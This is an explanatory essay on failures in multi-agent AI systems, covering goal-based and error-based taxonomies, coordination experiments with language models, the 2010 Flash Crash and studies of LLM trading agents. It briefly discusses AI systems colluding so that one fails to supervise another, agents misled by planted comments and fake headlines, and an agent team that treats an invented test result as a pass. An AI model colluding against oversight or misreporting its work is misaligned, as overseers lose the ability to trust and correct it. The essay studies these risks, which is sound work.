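# How Interacting AI Systems Fail: Errors and Exploitable Weaknesses versus Conflicting Goals

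## What it means for interacting AI systems to fail

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. Examples include trading programs on one stock exchange, language models that divide a programming job among themselves, and two self-driving cars that reach a narrow bridge at the same moment. Here, an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from people, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but note that the line between these and ordinary programs is not always clear.

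A system of interacting AI agents can fail for two broad reasons. The agents may competently pursue conflicting goals, or one of them may be faulty. A faulty agent may reason badly, do well in familiar conditions but fail in unfamiliar ones (brittleness), or have a flaw that another party can deliberately trigger (an exploitable weakness). A better model may fix a fault, but when goals conflict, it may only help each side pursue its own more efficiently. Checking each agent separately is not enough either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, guidance for organisations from Australia's Gradient Institute.

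### Three kinds of setting

Game theory describes an interaction by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the simplest case, a common-interest setting, all the players rank the outcomes identically. Two cars approaching each other on an unmarked road are an example.

| | Car 2 keeps left | Car 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
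| **Car 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is car 1's payoff and the second is car 2's. The cars have the same goal but can still crash, because nothing in the table favours left over right. Left–left and right–right are both Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Even highly capable cars will fail half the time if each picks a side by tossing its own coin.

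Agents have the same goal only if they want the same outcome. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have opposite interests, because each wants itself to win. Hammond and colleagues define a common interest as identical preferences over outcomes, like those of teammates who win or lose together. People rarely meet that standard, since even teammates care who scores, but one owner can easily give the same goal to a hundred copies of an AI system.

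Most dealings between agents are mixed-motive, meaning their goals partly agree and partly clash. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or confess and give evidence against the other.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A confesses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by confessing whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if B confesses. B faces the same payoffs. So both confess and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by staying silent. Neither has miscalculated, but the result lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse.

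Finally, in an opposed setting such as chess, one agent's gain is another's equal loss. The agents can still play badly, but they cannot meaningfully fail to cooperate, because no outcome helps one without hurting the other.

### Sorting failures by goals

Hammond and colleagues base their taxonomy on these settings. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach one outcome although another available outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition is much broader than the everyday meaning of the word. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake, and perhaps an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a way that harms others or that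 their principals do not want.

In addition to these three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to failure whatever the agents' goals. They are information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, difficulties with commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security. Hammond and colleagues recognise that many failures come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from agents competently pursuing objectives, and they discuss those failures under the risk factors.

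This division helpfully shows that every agent can do what its principal wants and the result can still be bad for all the principals, because the principals disagree. Research that aims only to make each AI system obey its owner will not address that problem. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, uses the same division to sort remedies. It treats miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents miss their own objectives, and recommends standards, shared conventions and better error handling. It attributes conflict and collusion to the nature of agents that maximise utility, and argues that such agents will misbehave under certain conditions regardless of their safety training. That follows for an agent that maximises a fixed utility function, but how closely a language model resembles one is an open question.

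The drawback shows in Hammond and colleagues' own report, where five of the thirteen case studies are labeled with risk factors but no failure mode. One is the stock-market Flash Crash of 2010. Another is a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles while a fresh copy answered ten factual questions about each. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The copies had no conflicting goals and did not collude. One could stretch miscoordination to fit, but the experiment is more plainly described as an accumulation of errors, and the taxonomy has no failure mode for that.

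A second limitation of the definition above is that it doesn't distinguish between causes of conflict. Two negotiating agents may miss a deal because one wants to hold out for more or because one misread the other's offer. Bargaining theory adds a third cause, private information, which can prevent a deal even when both agents reason well and neither bears ill will. All three cases count as conflict because the definition is based only on the agents' goals and the outcome.

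Other authors sort the field differently. Reid and colleagues consider agents that all belong to one organisation, and list six failure modes:

- unreliable behaviour that cascades from agent to agent
- failures of communication
- the shared weaknesses of agents built on similar models
- conformity, in which agents reinforce one another's errors
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want
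- mixed motives.

Only the last is about goals. Their reason is practical. They argue that most of the risk to organisations currently comes from models that can do too little. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) instead sort failures by the size of the group, from exchanges between two to five agents up to whole populations, and describe their scheme as conceptual and untested. An incident can therefore have several labels even when everyone agrees on the facts.

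### Sorting failures by errors

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019), published six years before Hammond and colleagues' work, starts instead from a problem that single systems have. Designers usually cannot give a system their true goal, so they give it a measurable substitute, a metric, which diverges from the goal when the system optimises it hard enough. When there are several agents, each also needs a model of what the others will do, but these models are always simplified, and many systems treat the other agents as noise. Manheim says a multi-agent failure occurs when other agents' actions lead an agent that can succeed in some circumstances to behave in a way that damages its own results.

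He describes five modes. In *accidental steering*, agents jointly push a system somewhere that none of them could have pushed it alone. For example, each agent's effect may be too small to move the system past the point where the metric stops tracking the goal, while their combined effect is large enough. Fishing fleets in separate regions, each watching only its local stock, can collapse a fish population this way. In *coordination failure*, agents clash even though their goals could be compatible, for instance by bidding against each other for a resource until they have little money left to use it.

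The remaining three modes involve an opponent and a victim. In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent looks for situations in which the victim's model of the world performs poorly and steers towards them. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it. In *goal co-option*, the opponent gets control of the computer that the victim runs on or relies on, and alters the victim's reward, data or output.

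Manheim's scheme has a clear place for exploitable weaknesses, which the goal-based taxonomy lacks. It cannot easily accommodate failures that involve no error. Manheim attributes all five modes to models that do not fully account for other agents' behaviour, but in the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners with perfect models of each other would still confess. Successful collusion also falls outside the scheme, because colluding agents do well for themselves.

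The two schemes treat the same incident very differently. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. Manheim lists this under accidental steering. Hammond and colleagues mention it in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets, as an amusing and harmless example.

### Cars that yield to opposite sides

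Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiment on miscoordination. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on traffic rules, using questions and answers that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. One copy learned a US convention of yielding to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The researchers then simulated a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. A version of GPT-4 that can process images turned each scene into text, and each driving model responded with an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

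The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it is less surprising given that the experimenters had trained the models to disagree. The experiment shows that two drivers can share the goal of letting an ambulance pass, each follow their own rules, and still fail to let it through. It does not estimate how often real cars would fail this way, and the experimenters acknowledge that the set-up may not reflect vehicles with complex sensors and continuous control. The models also date from the 2023 generation, which is old for this field.

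Newer models still have the problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several in a game where nobody had taught them opposite rules. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, tries to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses them 10, and declining to guess earns half a point. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game at once for 1 point. A pair that had agreed beforehand on what the light means would score 10, but a pair with no agreement should remove the wall and score 5.

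The models mostly took the risk of relying on the light, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used "on" for the cat, although it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean the dog and called this the natural convention. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. Among more recent models, more reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave the players a shared written statement of general coordination principles, the models consistently took the safe 5 points.

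Identical agents can fail too. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen language models play one-round games against copies of themselves, without communication, and told each player that its counterpart ran the same model. On their scale, 0 marks a Nash equilibrium, 1 the best joint result and −1 the worst. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 almost everywhere. Several smaller models did reasonably well when the players had to match, but fell below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. This is probably because two copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice, even when they need to make different ones.

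### Two questions to ask of a failure

Agents whose goals conflict may also make errors, and agents that fail through error might have reached the same outcome without it because of their goals, so it helps to assess goals and errors separately. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives formal grounds for doing so. It studies games in which each principal hands its decisions to one agent, and it measures alignment (how similar the players' preferences are) separately from capabilities (how well the players satisfy those preferences). Alignment is a property of the game, while capabilities concern how the agents play it, and the paper proves that each measure can take any value while the others stay fixed.

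Two test questions follow:

1. Would the failure have occurred if every agent had been fully competent, with its goals unchanged?
2. Would it have occurred if the agents' goals had agreed, with their competence unchanged?

Together they allow four answers.

| | Agreement on goals would have prevented it | Agreement on goals would not have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Full competence would have prevented it** | Either repair is enough: one agent tricks another that is easy to fool | A competence failure: the textbook priced at $24 million |
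| **Full competence would not have prevented it** | A clash of goals: the prisoner's dilemma | Neither repair is enough alone: two cars with rival aims and poor planning |

Competent sellers would notice that nobody buys a biology textbook for $24 million. Sellers who shared their profits but kept the same crude pricing rules would still drive the price up. Smarter prisoners would still confess, but if each cared about their combined payoff, silence would be the better choice whatever the other did.

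When an agent deceives a gullible one, the failure depends on both the victim's gullibility and the conflict between the agents' goals. The deception would fail if the victim were harder to fool, and the deceiver would have no reason to try it if the two agents had the same goal. Since either change would prevent the failure, people who argue over whether such an incident is "really" a security flaw or a hostile agent are arguing about which change to prefer.

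An example adapted from Sourbut and colleagues illustrates the last combination. Two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to each of them, and a beach road worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beach road. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so two competent cars both take it and get 3 each. If a shared coin toss decided which car took which road, they would get 4 each on average. If the cars also plan badly and cannot communicate, clearing the congestion takes both better planning and agreement on goals. Better planning alone leaves both on the autobahn, because each still gets more for itself there. Agreement on goals alone may not help either, because cars that cannot plan together can still end up on the same road.

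The first question is more useful if "fully competent" means only that each agent reasons, predicts and acts as well as it can with the information and means of commitment it has. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish an agent's individual capability, its skill at getting what it wants given what the others do, from collective capability, which includes the power to communicate and make binding commitments. If competence included collective capability, the prisoners could sign a contract to stay silent, and nearly every conflict would be a competence failure by definition.

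On that reading, some failures remain even when the systems make no errors and share a goal. Two flawless drivers with the same goal still crash half the time if they have no convention about which side of the road to use and no signal to go by. The cat-and-dog game separates the two kinds of shortfall. The gap between the models' actual scores and 5 is a failure of competence, while the gap between 5 and 10 comes from never having agreed on what the light means. The ambulance experiment is harder to classify. The drivers already shared a goal, so conflicting goals did not cause the failure, but whether a fully competent driver would have guessed that the other car followed foreign rules depends on what it could have known.

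Fixing only some of the causes of failure does not guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games every agent serves its principal perfectly and plays perfectly, yet the only equilibrium loses almost everything the group could have had. The same can happen when the agents' goals very nearly coincide. In other games, flawless play gives everyone the ideal result, but arbitrarily small lapses can bring the group close to the worst. The proofs show only that such games exist, and the researchers note that many games are more forgiving of small mistakes. In their simulations of small random games, alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate when there are only about ten possible outcomes.

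Researchers can rerun a failure with different goals or smarter agents only in experiments designed to separate unwillingness from inability. The answers to the two questions are therefore usually judgements, and can be wrong.

### Why outsiders must judge collusion

The same payoffs can describe two petrol stations, with keeping the price high in place of silence and cutting it in place of confession. The stations would like to both keep their prices high and get 3 each, while drivers would rather they didn't. A price war is a conflict for the stations, but for everyone else it is the market working as it should.

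Successful collusion is therefore not a failure when measured by the stations' own payoffs, so there is no failure to apply the two test questions to. The questions make sense only if the harm falls on people outside the group and "agreement on goals" means agreement between the group and those people. Bringing the two stations' goals closer to each other would make matters worse for drivers, and making the stations more competent might too.

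Hammond and colleagues similarly describe collusion as generally secretive cooperation at the expense of one or more other parties, but add some complications peculiar to AI. It is hard to ascribe an intention to a basic trading program, and existing law may not cover what it does. Collusion can also arise between agents whose interests are compatible from the start, with no competitive pressure to overcome. This matters for AI safety because several methods for keeping AI systems in check rely on one system criticising or supervising another, and they may fail if the two cooperate.

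Not all unplanned cooperation is bad, however. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets that shares its main title with the governance proposal, cites work by Idowu and colleagues on the problem of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, which they call the boundary problem. The agents' behaviour may look the same in both cases, so somebody has to check who is harmed by it.

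### A prediction about more capable agents

Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They allow that it may still cause problems in the near term, and in situations that demand split-second decisions or where communication takes too many resources. They don't expect conflict and collusion to recede in the same way, and warn that greater capability may make the outcomes worse. In both cases, the agents' goals are in tension with what would be good for the group or for outsiders, and more capable agents are better at achieving their goals.

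The same abilities could also help reduce conflict by letting agents search through more possible settlements, monitor agreements or mediate between people. But Hammond and colleagues suspect that AI systems that solved human cooperation problems might bring harder ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight with each other.

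## Trading programs in the Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. For a few minutes, the market lost nearly $1 trillion in value. The programs trading that day followed fairly simple rules and did not use language models, which makes it easier to see how they affected one another. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

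### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Investors use them to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time, and all E-mini trading took place electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

Investors were already nervous about the crisis in Greece, and buy orders were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) named as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned a lot of shares and wanted protection in case their prices fell. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order.

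Over the next thirteen minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and seldom hold anything for long, bought some of them at first. So did long-term investors and arbitrageurs. Arbitrageurs look for the same thing on sale at two prices, so they bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and at the same time sold shares in S&P 500 companies or in a fund that tracks the index. This was a sensible trade, but it spread the selling pressure from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

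The high-frequency traders had little room to buy more contracts. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that these traders' combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts. Shortly before 2:45:28, the traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

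At that point an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb, but many individual shares kept falling. The fall triggered stop-loss orders, which small investors had placed to sell a share if it dropped below a certain price, and few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares had nearly returned to their starting prices.

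### How selling led to faster selling

A volume rule sounds cautious. A seller that keeps to 9% of the trading never dominates the market, and it slows down when few others are trading. But the seller's own trades are part of the volume, and so are any trades they set off:

1. The program sells contracts to a high-frequency trader.
2. That trader doesn't want to keep them and sells them to another, who sells them again.
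3. Every resale adds to the volume, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.
4. A minute later, the program takes 9% of a larger number and sells faster.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economics blog post, describes the loop as positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a lower price attracts buyers, who stop the price from falling further.

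The loop is stronger when each contract changes hands more often. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the program starts by selling 9% of that, or 900. If each of those 900 changes hands six times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, they add 5,400 to the volume and bring it to 15,400. The program then sells 9% of the new volume, or 1,386. The table shows the program's sales in each minute for three rates of resale.

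| Trades per contract sold | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resale) | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | settles at 989 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | settles at 1,957 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | keeps growing |

The tipping point is a little over 11 trades per contract, because 9% of 11.1 is about 1. Below that, each extra contract sold leads to less than one extra sale in the next minute, so the program settles at a steady pace. Above it, sales grow until the order runs out or something else intervenes. These numbers are invented, and on the day of the crash, extra volume also came from arbitrage and frightened investors. The program sold faster in response to all of this volume, as if it meant the market could absorb more.

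A falling price usually slows selling, because most sellers hold back when they are offered too little. The program's rule didn't take price into account, so the falling price didn't slow its selling.

### The dispute over blame

Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts that had made about a third of E-mini trades by volume over the three days before the crash, and compared their buying and selling with the price second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as before it, but it changed for slower intermediaries, whom they call market makers. In a 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In the abstract of the published version, from 2017, they left this out and reported only that the high-frequency traders'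 trading pattern did not change. In both versions, the fast programs traded as they did every day, but during the crash somebody wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000.

CME defended the seller, arguing that the whole order made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day and that market sentiment had worsened well before the order began. The order's small share of volume is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of that volume may have been the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also found "no one culprit". He blamed bad economic news from Europe and a lack of buyers as well as the sale, and said that arbitrage had spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

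In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Large fake sell orders can make heavy selling seem imminent. The authorities said that Sarao had spoofed on 6 May and had contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but how much he added to the crash remains disputed. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues can't settle this, because its data include only orders that led to trades and so omit cancelled ones.

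### What interaction adds

A single faulty system was enough to cause a different trading disaster on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm had installed new software on its servers but missed one. The new software reused an old setting, which on the missed server switched on disused code that sent out order after order without registering that earlier ones had gone through. Other traders took the opposite side of these orders, as they would have done with anyone's.

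Knight could have found its fault by testing that server alone, but the fund company's program would probably have passed a similar test. Developers often test a trading program by replaying market data from a past day. The volume in a replay is fixed, so the program's own sales can't raise it. The loop that reveals the flaw never starts, because it needs other traders who can react.

The Flash Crash would probably not have happened on this scale if every trader had been fully competent, with its goals unchanged. The seller wanted to protect its portfolio, and selling contracts rapidly into a market with hardly any buyers was a poor way to do that. A seller able to predict the other traders' reactions would have watched the price and slowed down. But such crashes can happen even among competent traders. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a model by the economists Huang and Wang in which market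 makers behave optimally and the market still crashes without any bad news. Standing ready to buy costs money, so each market maker keeps only as much capacity as pays for itself, which is too little for a rare surge of selling.

The other test question is whether agreement on goals would have prevented the crash. The traders' goals conflicted in the ordinary way, since buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, but the crash could happen without any of them wanting it. If they had all shared their profits and losses, the high-frequency traders would have had less reason to pass their contracts on quickly, but the selling program would still have sold its 9% regardless of price. Agreement might therefore have reduced the fall, while a better selling rule would probably have prevented most of it. In this respect, the Flash Crash is more like the $24 million textbook than the prisoner's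 dilemma. Conflicting goals matter more if Sarao's fake orders contributed greatly to the crash, because he profited from misleading the other traders.

### Risk in the structure of the system

One could also object that the analysis should focus on how traders influenced one another rather than on their individual skill and goals. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, sorts risks by how the parts of a system influence one another. A January 2026 Help Net Security news report on the study, *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, summarizes the view that agents can each behave as designed while the structure of the system produces the harm.

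The study uses an existing classification of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that cannot be deduced from its individual parts. In a mechanical watch, the parts affect the whole but not the reverse, whereas in a market the traders make the price and the price then affects the traders. A system with both reinforcing and dampening feedback can settle into a balance, but one with only reinforcing feedback is unstable, like a nuclear chain reaction. Darius and colleagues regard such unstable loops as a likely source of large-scale risk, and give the example of language models that train on one another's mistakes.

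They also warn about strong coupling, often called tight coupling, in which parts depend on each other so closely that a disturbance in one quickly reaches the next. Arbitrage coupled the E-mini to hundreds of shares. This is useful on a normal day because it keeps the price of an index in line with the share prices of the companies in it.

This account fits the Flash Crash well, but it is better at describing a crash than predicting one. Darius and colleagues call their study exploratory and develop its risks through imagined scenarios, such as trading agents that follow one another in an electricity market. Structure alone also does not determine the outcome, since all three rows of the table above have the same loop and only one runs away. A regulator would need to measure the strength of the loop to know which kind of market it had.

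The structural view suggests a practical remedy, which is to add the missing dampening effect. One way is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. CME's version paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise have pushed the price outside a permitted range of 6 index points, or roughly half a per cent, in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving participants time to supply the missing buy orders.

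The timing supports that, although nobody can know how the price would have moved without the pause. The pause also protected only its own market. CME Group itself called for an end to "stub quotes" in the stock market, which are placeholder orders at absurd prices that allow a valuable share to sell for a penny.

### Trading agents built on language models

Language models now trade too. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, report that the American broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. These agents can read news and explain their reasoning, which might help them recognise a senseless fall and buy. But *Agentic Trading (2026)*, a survey of the field, warns that agents with similar training may adopt similar strategies and then all try to leave the same position at once. It calls the resulting risk of a flash crash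 "mechanistically plausible".

The Flash Crash of 2010 was a cascading failure, in which trouble in one part caused trouble in the parts connected to it. Agents built on similar models can also have a somewhat different problem, correlated failure, in which they go wrong together because they share a cause, even if none of them affects another.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike such agents are. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders that simply responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. What remained can be called the model's quirks. If N traders have quirks with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

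(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because their independent quirks cancel out, but the second stays the same. For these models σ² was 0.021 and the second term 0.010, so even an unlimited number of traders would remove only about half the variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that finding holds, buying models from several suppliers will do little to spread the risk. But the result rests on 21 pairs drawn from seven models, and because each model appears in six pairs, the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be.

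Thinking alike is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which some traders ran on the same language model and the rest bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the price tracked it more closely when more of the traders were language models. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower estimate. With only language-model traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% for all three models when the comments were harmless.

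The test was harsh because the agents had no other source to check the comments against. In a real market, some traders would have better information and could profit by correcting the price. The result still suggests that the stabilising effect of capable agents depends on what they read.

Wang and Saxena tested whether AI trading agents could cause a crash. They first gave three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a single holding of shares, and all three sold all of it after one fake headline. The models also sold everything when shown the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. Even without an attacker, 400 agents that sold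 when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. The number of agents needed to cause a crash in a real market depends on how much each one holds and how many other buyers there are, and any simulation has to rely on assumptions about both.

Limit Up-Limit Down, the circuit breaker that US exchanges now apply to individual large shares, was not triggered in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Two controls on the agents removed both effects: an automatic freeze on orders that doesn't wait for the language model to respond, and a fixed loss limit enforced outside the model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found no such freeze described in any of them. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a loss limit outside the model.

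## Teams of language models that share a goal

The traders in the Flash Crash worked for different owners who wanted different prices. Developers also build teams of language-model agents that work for one owner on one task, such as writing a program. Each agent has a role and exchanges messages and files with the others. The agents can work on several parts at once and check one another's results. Since they are all supposed to work toward the same outcome, these teams show how much can go wrong without conflicting goals.

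### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) analyses 1,642 runs by teams of language models, built with seven open-source frameworks for assembling and running groups of agents. Their tasks covered programming, mathematics and everyday jobs with apps and websites. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, the agents imitate a software company, with roles such as programmer and tester. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as e-mail or music. The teams failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. The tasks also differed between frameworks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. Most of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

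Six experts first read about 150 of the transcripts, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They had no ready-made list of failures, and sorted what they found into 14 kinds. Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts independently, five at a time, and refined the definitions after each round. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

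A value of 0 means the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. They reached 0.88, so people who have discussed the definitions at length can apply them consistently, at least to a handful of runs.

OpenAI's language model o1 labelled the full set. It matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 74% agreement because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures that the experts had found, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not.

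The third version of the paper gives the following shares, which differ from those in earlier versions.

| Category | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| **System design (44%)** | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside one's role (1.5%) |
| **Inter-agent misalignment (32%)** | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
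| **Task verification (24%)** | checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all the failures found, not of runs.

Cemri and colleagues use "inter-agent misalignment" to mean breakdowns in communication and coordination, not conflicting goals. In the most common failure of this kind, an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. The study has no matching runs by single agents, so it can't show how many of the failures came from working in a team.

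A labelled failure is also not always the reason a task went wrong. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, apparently with only about 30 runs of each. In MetaGPT, the agents violated the task's requirements in a third of the successful runs but only a sixth of the unsuccessful ones. Failure to recognise when to stop occurred only in unsuccessful runs, which the researchers take as a sign that it is especially harmful. But with so few runs, that finding probably rests on about two cases per framework.

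### A bug fix that went nowhere

HyperAgent, a framework for repairing software, uses a Planner to direct a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs it. In one failed run, the team had to fix a bug that blocked input to on-screen controls, such as sliders, in the charting library matplotlib.

1. The Navigator found the code for the controls. It also worked out a possible repair, although that wasn't its job.
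2. It sent the Planner the code but left out the repair.
3. The Executor later returned some test output and stated that this was "just an example".
4. The Planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the software had passed.

The transcript contains no sign that any agent was trying to make the repair fail. The Navigator did its job, and the Executor made clear that its output wasn't a real result. The Planner's misreading was probably the most damaging step, because it led the rest of the team to treat an invented result as fact.

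In a simpler failure, a team built with the framework AG2 had to find a forgotten quiz score, given the other eight scores and the average of all nine, which was 70. One agent miscounted the known scores as nine and got 130 instead of 60, even though none of the known scores was above 100. Its partner only told it to keep going, and the team submitted 130.

### How errors add up over many steps

If a task takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If a checker catches 60% of the errors at each step and gets them fixed, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2%, and the chance that all five succeed rises to 0.98⁵, or 90%.

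Checkers can also damage good work, for instance by changing something that was already right. The last column of the table shows the results if the checker spoils 1% of the correct steps.

| Steps | No check | Check catches 60% of errors | Same check, but it spoils 1% of correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 55% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 22% |

Correct steps are 19 times as common as faulty ones here, so the team would do better without the checker once it turns more than about 3% of the correct steps into faulty ones.

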